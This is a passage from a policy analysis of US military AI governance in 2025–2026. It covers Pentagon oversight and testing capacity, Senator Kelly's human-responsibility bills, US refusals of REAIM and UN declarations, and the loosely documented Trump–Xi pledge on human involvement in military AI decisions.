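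Lawyers still review weapons despite the push for speed, but they now have less time for some reviews. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. He asked lawyers to finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and exempted systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Ten days may be plenty for a radio jammer but would be short for a system that chose its own targets near civilians. The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and applies only to defence against drones, so it is weak evidence about legal review in general. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

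The same measure of the Declaration calls on states to consider how AI could help protect civilians, and the US record on this is worse. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm programme, whose staff could have advised on the question. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone dedicated to preventing and analysing civilian harm. Trump's memorandum claims that AI can enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians", but it assigns nobody to check whether AI does so.

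On senior oversight, the Directive's double review is more demanding than the Declaration's standard, which is only that senior officials oversee high-consequence uses "effectively and appropriately". Outsiders can't tell how well the double review works. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

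Oversight of the department's other AI has become weaker. In August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer, who had reported to the deputy secretary, was moved down a level to report to the under secretary for research. The order's stated purpose was to drive AI adoption (Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025)). An under secretary is still a senior official, so the move does not by itself breach the Declaration. The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which is stronger evidence that oversight has weakened. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had faced problems in that period which more collaboration could have eased (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*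 (2026)). When the council resumed, it still had no charter stating its purpose or how often it should meet.

The officials responsible blamed other priorities, including the need to write guidance on generative AI. So in at least one documented case, the arrival of these models drew staff away from routine oversight, although writing the guidance was useful oversight work too. The weakness also predates Trump's return. The Biden administration asked other countries to oversee military AI before it had finished arranging its own oversight. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that two basic documents defining the AI office's authority had still been drafts that June, and that other parts of the department were unclear about the office's role.

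The newest organisation may add to the confusion. Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, aims to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. In a memorandum of 30 November, its leaders planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year, but noted that if no legislation followed, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They described the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgement, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission proves little. Still, the plan would let a command focused on speed take shape before Congress had agreed what limits to place on it.

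### Testing is where the argument is weakest

Trump's memorandum orders agencies to draw up standard methods for testing AI used in national security and calls for a dedicated test range. As written, this fits the Declaration well. Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, but adds that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it".

The department's capacity to test weapons and teach its guidelines has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, to cut its staff by about half. The cut was not specific to AI, but it left fewer independent experts to examine new weapons just as their software was becoming harder to predict. The Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidelines, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told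 GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, is the best public evidence of what happens inside projects. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks for putting Responsible AI into practice, and by April 2026 it had not completed 29 of them. GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, as a responsible team should. But four said their project's requirements did not match the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The answers about monitoring are hard to reconcile with the Declaration's call for testing throughout a system's life.

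The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February, and GAO did not choose them to represent the rest of the military. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, one on staffing and one on the council. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier.

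Other changes are consistent with the survey. In his counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth tells officials to grant interim approvals when testing suggests that risks are low or manageable, so that units can use a system while others complete the longer-term paperwork. He also stops one service from repeating another's safety review of the same system for the same use. Reusing good test results is sensible, but a review done in one setting could be used to approve a system for another, where its sensors may perform differently.

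Testing may also lack independence. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a single task force handles operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give that command its own authority over operational tests, so a body praised for fielding drones quickly would also decide whether they were ready. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* raises the same problem with suppliers, who are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing technology they profit from.

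Supporters of compatibility can point out that none of this follows from adopting AI. A December 2025 GAO report made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted by Military Times, thinks responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI". If the GAO and Daniels are right, a faster programme needs more testers, and the Pentagon could hire them without giving up any models.

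Hegseth, however, sees a trade-off between speed and care. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ, he argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A defence secretary may reasonably accept some risk to keep up with a rival, but he cannot also offer his department as proof that it can move fast without taking less care. The argument that adoption makes the norm persuasive needs that proof. The public record on testing is therefore evidence that the Pentagon's current way of adopting AI is incompatible with restraint, but not that adoption and restraint are incompatible in principle.

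### What outsiders cannot see

Training against automation bias is the measure most relevant to GenAI.mil, because users may trust a chatbot's answer simply because it is fluent. Trump's memorandum ordered a curriculum by early October 2026 on what current AI can and cannot do. Project Agincourt was also due to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. These are only plans for training, and no published figure shows how many users can recognise a bad answer. Daniels wants service members to know when they should not hand a decision to a machine, but the shortage of staff in the Responsible AI Division makes that harder to teach.

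The Pentagon has a firmer rule on auditability for software written with AI. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. People must review AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety, and suppliers must let designated officials audit and monitor the use of their services (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). These requirements go some way beyond the Declaration's general wording, and they show that the Pentagon can write careful rules while adopting AI quickly.

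However, it covers software development, and a model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets is a harder case. Commercial laboratories hold the information about frontier models that defence personnel should be able to audit under the Declaration, and Nguyen describes the government as a customer for technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon obtained a right to inspect how its suppliers trained their models. One clause in Trump's memorandum would help by barring suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so that units should be relying on the same model that testers examined.

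The same clause bars a supplier from disabling a system. This is consistent with the Declaration's call for a way to shut systems down, because the Declaration places that power with the state. Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon must stay within limits of time and place, and otherwise break off or seek operator input. Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The rules therefore match the Declaration. Information on how often fielded weapons have failed to stop, and how quickly their operators noticed, is not public.

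A working off switch may also be of limited use for decision support. Staff can easily close a chatbot, but they may feel unable to do so once their headquarters plans around its answers. The reported use of Claude in Iran after Hegseth's ban suggests this kind of dependence.

### Senator Kelly's bills

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wants Congress to settle some of this by law. On 4 June 2026, a day before Trump signed his memorandum, he introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, listed as S. 4682 in wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish requirements for human judgment* (2026). The bill would turn the main principles of Directive 3000.09 into statute and extend them beyond autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's other AI. It uses "ultimate human responsibility" to mean that commanders and operators can understand, supervise, intervene in or terminate the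 use of force, and comply with American and international law. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* also describes a central database of failures, near misses and strikes that did not match a commander's intent, modelled on aviation's reporting systems.

His companion bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills of its personnel and work out how to preserve independent judgement when the systems fail. He introduced it with Tom Cotton, a Republican senator who strongly supports military AI. The two bills would give at least officials and members of Congress the information on training and failures that is missing from the record.

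Legislation would also make the rules harder to change. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 whenever it chooses, and Hegseth's January strategy lets officials waive requirements that are not set by statute. Nguyen argues that putting such rules into law "turns a posture into a clear, credible commitment". Foreign governments that expect each new president to reverse the last one's policy would have more reason to rely on an act of Congress than on a Pentagon directive.

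The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a version of Kelly's measure in its draft of the annual defence bill that June, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The draft becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would forbid using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Almost the same phrase was removed from the Political Declaration in 2023, so the committee's draft would hold the Pentagon to a standard that the United States no longer asks other countries to meet.

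## Why Washington stopped signing multilateral declarations

The United States endorsed the documents from the first two REAIM summits, but not the one from the third, in February 2026. At the UN, it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the follow-up a year later. Both reversals came as the Pentagon was adopting frontier models, but the timing is only limited evidence that the models caused them.

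### Three summits, three documents

Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, started REAIM. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 50 states endorsed a Call to Action, including the United States and China, according to RSIS. In this short, general document, governments affirmed that people remain responsible for the decisions they make with military AI, invited each other to draw up national strategies and principles, and agreed to keep talking. Washington and Beijing could both endorse it easily because hardly any conduct would have clearly violated it.

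More than 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. The Blueprint called for appropriate human involvement in the use of force, warned that AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction, and called for human control over actions that inform or execute a decision on nuclear use. Beijing's reasons for refusing are unclear. It may have objected to the breadth of the nuclear clause, since two months later in Lima Xi accepted a narrower version that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Or it may have been willing to make such a pledge to Washington but not in a forum run by American allies.

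The third summit, postponed from the second half of 2025, met in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed its outcome document, Pathways to Action, by the close (Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Three weeks later RSIS counted 40, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs afterwards published a list of 45. The closing-day figure therefore exaggerates the loss of support, though 45 is still more than a quarter below the total for Seoul. Neither China nor the United States is on the list, whereas at least one of them endorsed every earlier REAIM document.

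Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) presented as a step from principles to practice, is the most detailed of the three documents. It recommends that governments test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents, and give personnel structured training before they use a system in operations. It also encourages each state to name a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Internationally, states should share their methods for legal review, consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, and explore visits to each other's facilities. The document also allows for the possibility that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence will arrive before anyone can develop ways to test it.

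But the wording is soft ("consider", "encourage", "explore"), and states need to share information only when doing so is consistent with national security. The drafters also left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. That may well be true of states with no policy on military AI, but it is a weaker explanation for the United States, because the Political Declaration already covered testing, training, legal review, defined uses and auditing. A government that still stood by the Declaration could have endorsed most of Pathways to Action without changing its policies.

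One paragraph would have been more awkward for Washington because in it the endorsing states take note of the UN's work on military AI, including a resolution the United States had voted against two months earlier.

### What Washington and Beijing said about A Coruña

No official American explanation for the refusal to sign at A Coruña has come to light. China's foreign ministry published an account of what its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates it. Li said countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapon systems under human control. He also said that China would keep building AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race, and that the UN should play "its due role". These remarks don't explain why China didn't sign, although the last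 one suggests that Beijing would rather settle such rules at the UN, where it has more support.

Jin Liang, a reporter at *Beijing Daily*, offered a fuller explanation, also in Geopolitechs. He wrote that China found phrases like "responsible use" too vague and saw nothing in the document to offset the advantage of states that had started early. By his account, China also feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance, and it wanted room for its own military AI while it caught up. He thought the United States had refused to sign in order to protect its lead, keep its deployments flexible, and write the rules with allies instead of with China. Jin also saw both countries as hindered by the difficulty of verifying promises about secret systems and by technology that changes faster than the rules.

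This is a journalist's analysis, not Chinese policy, and parts of it conflict. A declaration too vague to be worth signing is unlikely to restrict China's research. Jin also writes of an American refusal to accept binding rules, although the document was non-binding. Still, his account of China's position implies that a state can refuse to sign because it is behind. If so, an American lead would make Chinese signatures harder to get, at least for texts that treat both countries alike.

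### The record at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had sponsored REAIM, also sponsored the resolution. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them, and encouraged states to offer developing countries voluntary help. Two more resolutions followed in 2025. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on such drafts before the full Assembly does.

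| Resolution | What it provides for | For–against–abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | A report on military AI and on states' views of it | 165–2–6 (committee) | For |
| 80/58 (2025) | Three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva | 167–5–5 (Assembly) | Against |
| 80/23 (2025) | Human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | 115–8–44 (committee) | Against |

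In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against a United Nations draft resolution on military artificial intelligence, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in opposing resolution 80/58, according to a UN summary of the vote. Few other states followed the American reversal, and the number voting in favour rose slightly.

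Washington did explain this refusal. It told the committee that it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. It feared a global regime that would place "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. This reasoning is out of proportion to the resolution, which set up a three-day meeting and a factual summary. But the mention of warfighters matters because American officials were directly connecting their refusal to the freedom of their own forces.

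UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, and the United States did not attend (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Participants heard about systems such as Maven, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran that year. They discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding, and nobody expected agreement in three days. South Korea's ambassador asked states to think about next steps before the autumn session.

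That autumn the Dutch and Korean resolution passed for a third year running, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a similarly large majority for a separate text on weapons. In November, the Geneva weapons conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Washington helped to weaken the result but did not block it, so its refusals in this period were not total.

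### Did refusal come before adoption?

If the Pentagon's use of frontier models caused the United States to refuse to sign declarations, that use should have begun before the refusals. The table compares the two timelines.

| Date | American diplomacy | American military adoption |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Endorses the Blueprint in Seoul | Some federal agencies already use Claude |
| November 2024 | Votes for the UN resolution; joins the Lima statement | Claude is available on secret-level networks through Palantir |
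| February 2025 | Refuses to sign the Paris summit's statement | The Pentagon begins using Claude a month later, by Anthropic's account |
| November 2025 | Votes against both UN resolutions | Four companies hold prototype contracts; GenAI.mil opens a month later |
| February 2026 | Does not endorse Pathways to Action | GenAI.mil passes one million users |
| June 2026 | Stays away from the Geneva talks | Eight companies have agreements for classified networks |

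The best evidence that military use of commercial AI models did not cause Washington to stop signing multilateral declarations is its refusal to sign one in Paris in February 2025. At the AI Action Summit, the United States declined to join about sixty governments, including China's, in supporting a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. The refusal came five months before the Pentagon's July contracts and ten months before GenAI.mil, when US forces had not yet come to depend on the technology.

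However, the Paris statement was about civilian AI, so the US refusal to sign it can show the administration's general attitude but not what it would have done with a military text. Refusing to sign in Paris also did not always mean refusing later declarations. Britain refused too, partly because it thought the statement dealt poorly with national security, but it endorsed Pathways to Action a year later.

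The diplomatic calendar makes the test less decisive. No REAIM summit or General Assembly vote on military AI fell between Trump's return to office in January 2025 and the July contracts, so his administration did not have to accept or refuse a military declaration before signing the contracts. It first refused military texts in November 2025, four months after the contracts. Based on the timing of military declarations alone, the adoption of commercial AI could have contributed to these refusals.

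In 2024, the Biden administration kept endorsing multilateral declarations on military AI while frontier models were entering the government, so adopting AI does not by itself stop a government from signing. It might do so once use is widespread enough, because the government had much less to protect in 2024, with a few early users, than in 2026, with a million people on GenAI.mil.

Dependence on the models cannot have caused the Paris refusal, but the wish to have them could have. A government that plans to deploy a technology quickly has a reason to refuse limits before it has bought anything, and the Trump administration made its ambitions for AI plain from its first weeks.

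### A wider hostility to UN texts

The administration also refused texts with little or no connection to military AI, and military use of frontier models can explain little of those refusals. On 12 February 2026, a week after A Coruña, the General Assembly approved a panel of 40 scientists to study the effects and risks of AI (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said Washington would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*.

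An even clearer case is a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which has nothing to do with AI. The First Committee approved it on 29 October 2026 by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against. States had adopted the same resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a report from the minor Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Trump was already in office in 2025, so US hostility seems to have hardened during his term rather than being at full strength from his first day.

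The United States still joins some multilateral texts. In the same statement that explained its vote against 80/58, the American delegation said it was pleased to join the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution, although it disowned references to gender and to the UN's development goals in the underlying report. It also offered to discuss military AI with other nations outside the UN, yet the United States did not sign at A Coruña, which was outside the UN. The drafters' deference to UN resolutions may have been part of the reason, or the offer may have covered only talks whose membership Washington could choose.

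Writing for the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare connects the 2025 votes more closely to AI policy. His *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes the American position as consistent with Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI and with the technology industry's complaint that even mild international controls would hold it back. American officials have since said much the same. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the Security Council in September 2026 the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of using that position to protect a technological monopoly.

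Dislike of UN texts and the desire for a lead in AI probably both contributed. The desire to lead in AI cannot explain the small-arms vote, and a general dislike of the UN does not fully explain why the delegation mentioned its warfighters. Dislike of UN texts accounts for the refusals on civilian AI, military AI and small arms, while military adoption of AI could account for only some of them.

### Greenland, China and nuclear weapons

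Relations between the United States and Europe were unusually bad when delegates met in A Coruña, because European governments feared that Trump might try to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. Several people at the summit told Reuters that uncertainty over transatlantic ties had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This explains other governments' behaviour better than Washington's, because Washington had already voted against the UN resolutions three months earlier.

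It does not explain every European government either. Denmark, which had the most reason to resent American pressure, endorsed Pathways to Action, as did 21 other members of the European Union. The five missing from Spain's list are Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All but Slovakia border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they may have been reluctant to sign something Washington had refused to sign, or to discourage weapons they might need against a Russian attack. But Finland, which has the longest Russian border in the EU, did sign.

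China's departure from REAIM came too early to explain Washington's. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 knowing that China would not, so it did not then make Chinese participation a condition. China's absence may have mattered more to an administration already worried about falling behind. It would at least have made refusal easier to defend at home, since supporters of the document could not claim that it restrained the Chinese army.

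Nuclear-armed states have their own reasons to refuse limits, and those reasons explain the vote on resolution 80/23 well. The resolution would have humans control and oversee nuclear command and communications systems that include AI, a wider commitment than the Lima statement. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, as RSIS notes. They included Britain and France, which had joined the United States in 2022 in promising human control over nuclear use. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* adds that some allies under nuclear protection did the same. The American vote against the resolution is therefore weak evidence about Trump's influence, and even weaker evidence about the influence of chatbots at the Pentagon.

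Nuclear weapons do not explain the other refusals. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were the only nuclear-armed states to vote against Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, and no nuclear-armed state abstained. Pathways to Action, the A Coruña document, has no clause on nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed it. If nuclear weapons were the reason, Washington should have found it easier to accept than the document it signed in Seoul, which did have such a clause.

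### Why fewer other states signed

Endorsements of REAIM documents fell from more than 60 to 45 while the US military's adoption of AI accelerated, but the accounts from A Coruña contain little evidence that adoption caused the decline. The argument that adoption undercuts diplomacy is mostly that other governments lose interest in restraint when they see American forces rushing ahead.

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since each wanted responsible limits but did not want to be the only one observing them. He named Russia and China as the countries moving very fast. He did not mention the United States, perhaps out of politeness to an ally. He also said the speed of adoption made work on responsible use more urgent.

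Some observers blame competition from the UN talks, which are open to any government. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea were behind both REAIM and the UN effort. That is a weak objection, since the sponsors may regard the two as complementary while other governments, with few diplomats to spare, choose the one with universal membership. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, said REAIM was at an inflection point, and UNIDIR (2026) links REAIM's future to the growth of the UN talks.

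Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, find that international efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025, the year of the Pentagon's contracts. At the UN, 167 governments supported talks on military AI that the United States opposed. Voting for talks commits a government to less than endorsing a list of national practices, so this support is weak evidence that governments would accept real limits. It is better evidence that the US military's adoption of AI had not discouraged other governments from discussing limits.

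### One administration chose both policies

When the Trump administration took office, the government used a few frontier models and regularly signed declarations on military AI. The administration expanded the use of these models and stopped signing declarations. Wanting American forces to be free to use AI as they see fit is a reason both to buy it quickly and to refuse to sign documents about how to use it, so the two policies would appear together even if neither affected the other. They might also have reinforced each other, with each new contract giving the Pentagon another reason to object to the next declaration.

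Separating these possibilities would require one administration that adopted AI quickly and kept signing declarations, and another that adopted it slowly and refused to sign. Biden's last months are close to the first case, but adoption was still small. Trump's first months are close to the second, but the period was too short, and the only text the administration refused to sign was a civilian one. The models also improved a great deal over this time, so a Democratic president with the models of 2026 might have guarded them more closely than Biden guarded those of 2024.

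Heavy military use of AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to reject multilateral texts on the subject. Ukraine uses AI-guided drones in a war for its survival and still endorsed Pathways to Action. Burundi voted against the UN resolution on military AI with no comparable programme to protect. Israel, which has used AI extensively in targeting, voted with the United States. That fits the adoption explanation better, but Israel often votes with the United States on other subjects too.

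The State Department's instructions to its delegations might show whether the Pentagon asked them to refuse to sign, and why. Without those instructions, a change of administration would be the most informative event. If a later administration kept frontier models throughout the armed forces and resumed endorsing texts like Pathways to Action, it would be very unlikely that adopting the models had stopped its predecessor from endorsing them.

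## Whether the pledges on human control grew weaker or wider

The Trump administration repeatedly refused multilateral texts on military AI, yet in November 2026 it announced a pledge with China that sounds wider than anything Biden obtained. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two years later that humans must be involved in any military decision made with AI. Most of the US military's adoption of frontier models took place between those two meetings, so the Shenzhen understanding is a useful test of whether adoption hinders agreement. Its value as a test depends on what the two leaders agreed, and there is little public evidence of that.

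### Human control in the Washington readouts

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Washington that September. China's readout included a line that AI "must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks (2026) describes as an echo of the Lima pledge. The American readout announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no press account mentions a similar line on human control in it.

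China also released a list of eight outcomes on which it said the leaders had reached consensus. Xinhua's summary, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the dialogue and the incident channel but not human control. Beijing therefore seems to have treated human control as a position Xi put to Trump, not one Trump had accepted. Press coverage fits this reading. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, attributes the readout's AI proposals to Xi, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

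Xi's phrase covered all AI, so it could apply to a missile, a hospital's software or a chatbot. That makes it wider than the Lima statement but much vaguer. According to War on the Rocks, China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security, so "human control" may partly mean the party's own control. The two governments also did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House announced that they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's English summary of the outcomes still used "artificial intelligence".

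### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

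China's account is less specific. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). That sentence does not mention armed forces, and it describes what Xi wanted, not what Trump had accepted. Xi had said almost the same in September, when nobody claimed a military agreement, so repeating it is weak evidence that he had accepted anything new. But Xinhua's wording does not contradict Bessent, because AI includes military AI and leaders can agree on things that their governments leave out of a readout.

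Trump has confirmed a plan for guardrails, but only his Treasury secretary has described a military agreement. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," Trump told reporters on 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments had yet to act on this, and he gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing. He may not have been thinking of armed forces. He introduced the guardrails by saying that the technology "may be too super", and he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. KJZZ also reports that a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace his cyber director.

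VOA found that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen that day, reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date for it. The declaration was an obvious place to renew the Lima pledge and extend it to Russia. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters account in The Korea Times, does not mention a commitment to human control. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

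The White House did not answer questions about the agreement before Frudd's story appeared. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. No later text has come to light, nor has a Chinese denial. Beijing's silence slightly supports Bessent's account, since a government might well correct a false claim about its leader. But it might also let a false claim stand if it welcomed the claim and did not expect to be held to it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could have put the understanding in writing.

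Bessent was in a good position to know what the leaders had said. He had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, before the September summit, when American officials proposed the dialogue on AI. But he has no authority over American forces, and neither Reuters nor VOA quotes a defence official from either country confirming the agreement.

The two governments also gave different accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Both announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their readouts and found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments at least published the disputed phrase in May, whereas after Shenzhen only the American account included the words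 "military decisions".

### Lima, Washington and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in general | Military decisions made with AI, or only major ones |
| Human role | Control | Control | Involvement |
| Form | Affirmation by both leaders in a published readout | A line in China's readout | An American official's account on television |
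| Who vouches for it | The White House | China | The US Treasury secretary; China confirms only that Xi called for human control of AI |
| Definitions | None, though "nuclear weapons" hardly needs one | None | None; "major" and "involved" are both open |
| Means of checking | None | None | None announced |

By Bessent's account, the pledge on human control widened greatly between Lima and Shenzhen, from the use of nuclear weapons, which no leader has ordered since 1945, to military decisions, which armed forces make all day.

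But the human's role may have shrunk. Someone who types in an objective and starts a system is "involved" in what it does next. To be in control, that person would also need to understand what the system proposes and be able to refuse or stop it. Senator Kelly's definition of human responsibility is closer to control than to involvement. Bessent was speaking in a live interview and may not have chosen "involved" with legal precision, but since there is no text, his wording is the only evidence of what the standard is.

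The change in form weakens the pledge further, because other governments can quote a published sentence back to its author. If Chinese forces let an AI system begin an attack, an American diplomat could cite what Bessent told CNBC, but a Chinese diplomat could reply that Xi had spoken only of AI in general. With the Lima pledge, the American could at least cite a sentence that the White House had published at the time as the leaders' joint position.

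None of the three gives either country a way to check whether the other is complying. According to Global Times, the two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which might help them talk after an accident. Even with the memorandum, an American officer could not tell whether a human had approved a Chinese strike, because a missile launched by a person looks the same from the outside as one launched by a program.

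Nobody has withdrawn the Lima statement, so the Shenzhen understanding does not have to replace it. If both stand, humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons and be involved in other military decisions. But Biden made the Lima pledge, and Trump does not appear to have repeated it in writing at either of his autumn meetings with Xi.

### Three versions of one promise

Bessent described the agreement in three ways in the same interview, and each is a different promise. He began with "any military decisions" and then narrowed this to "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

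| Hypothetical case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's guns fire automatically at incoming drones | Needs a human | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A drone chooses and attacks a vehicle during an offensive that a general ordered | Needs a human | Unclear | Allowed |
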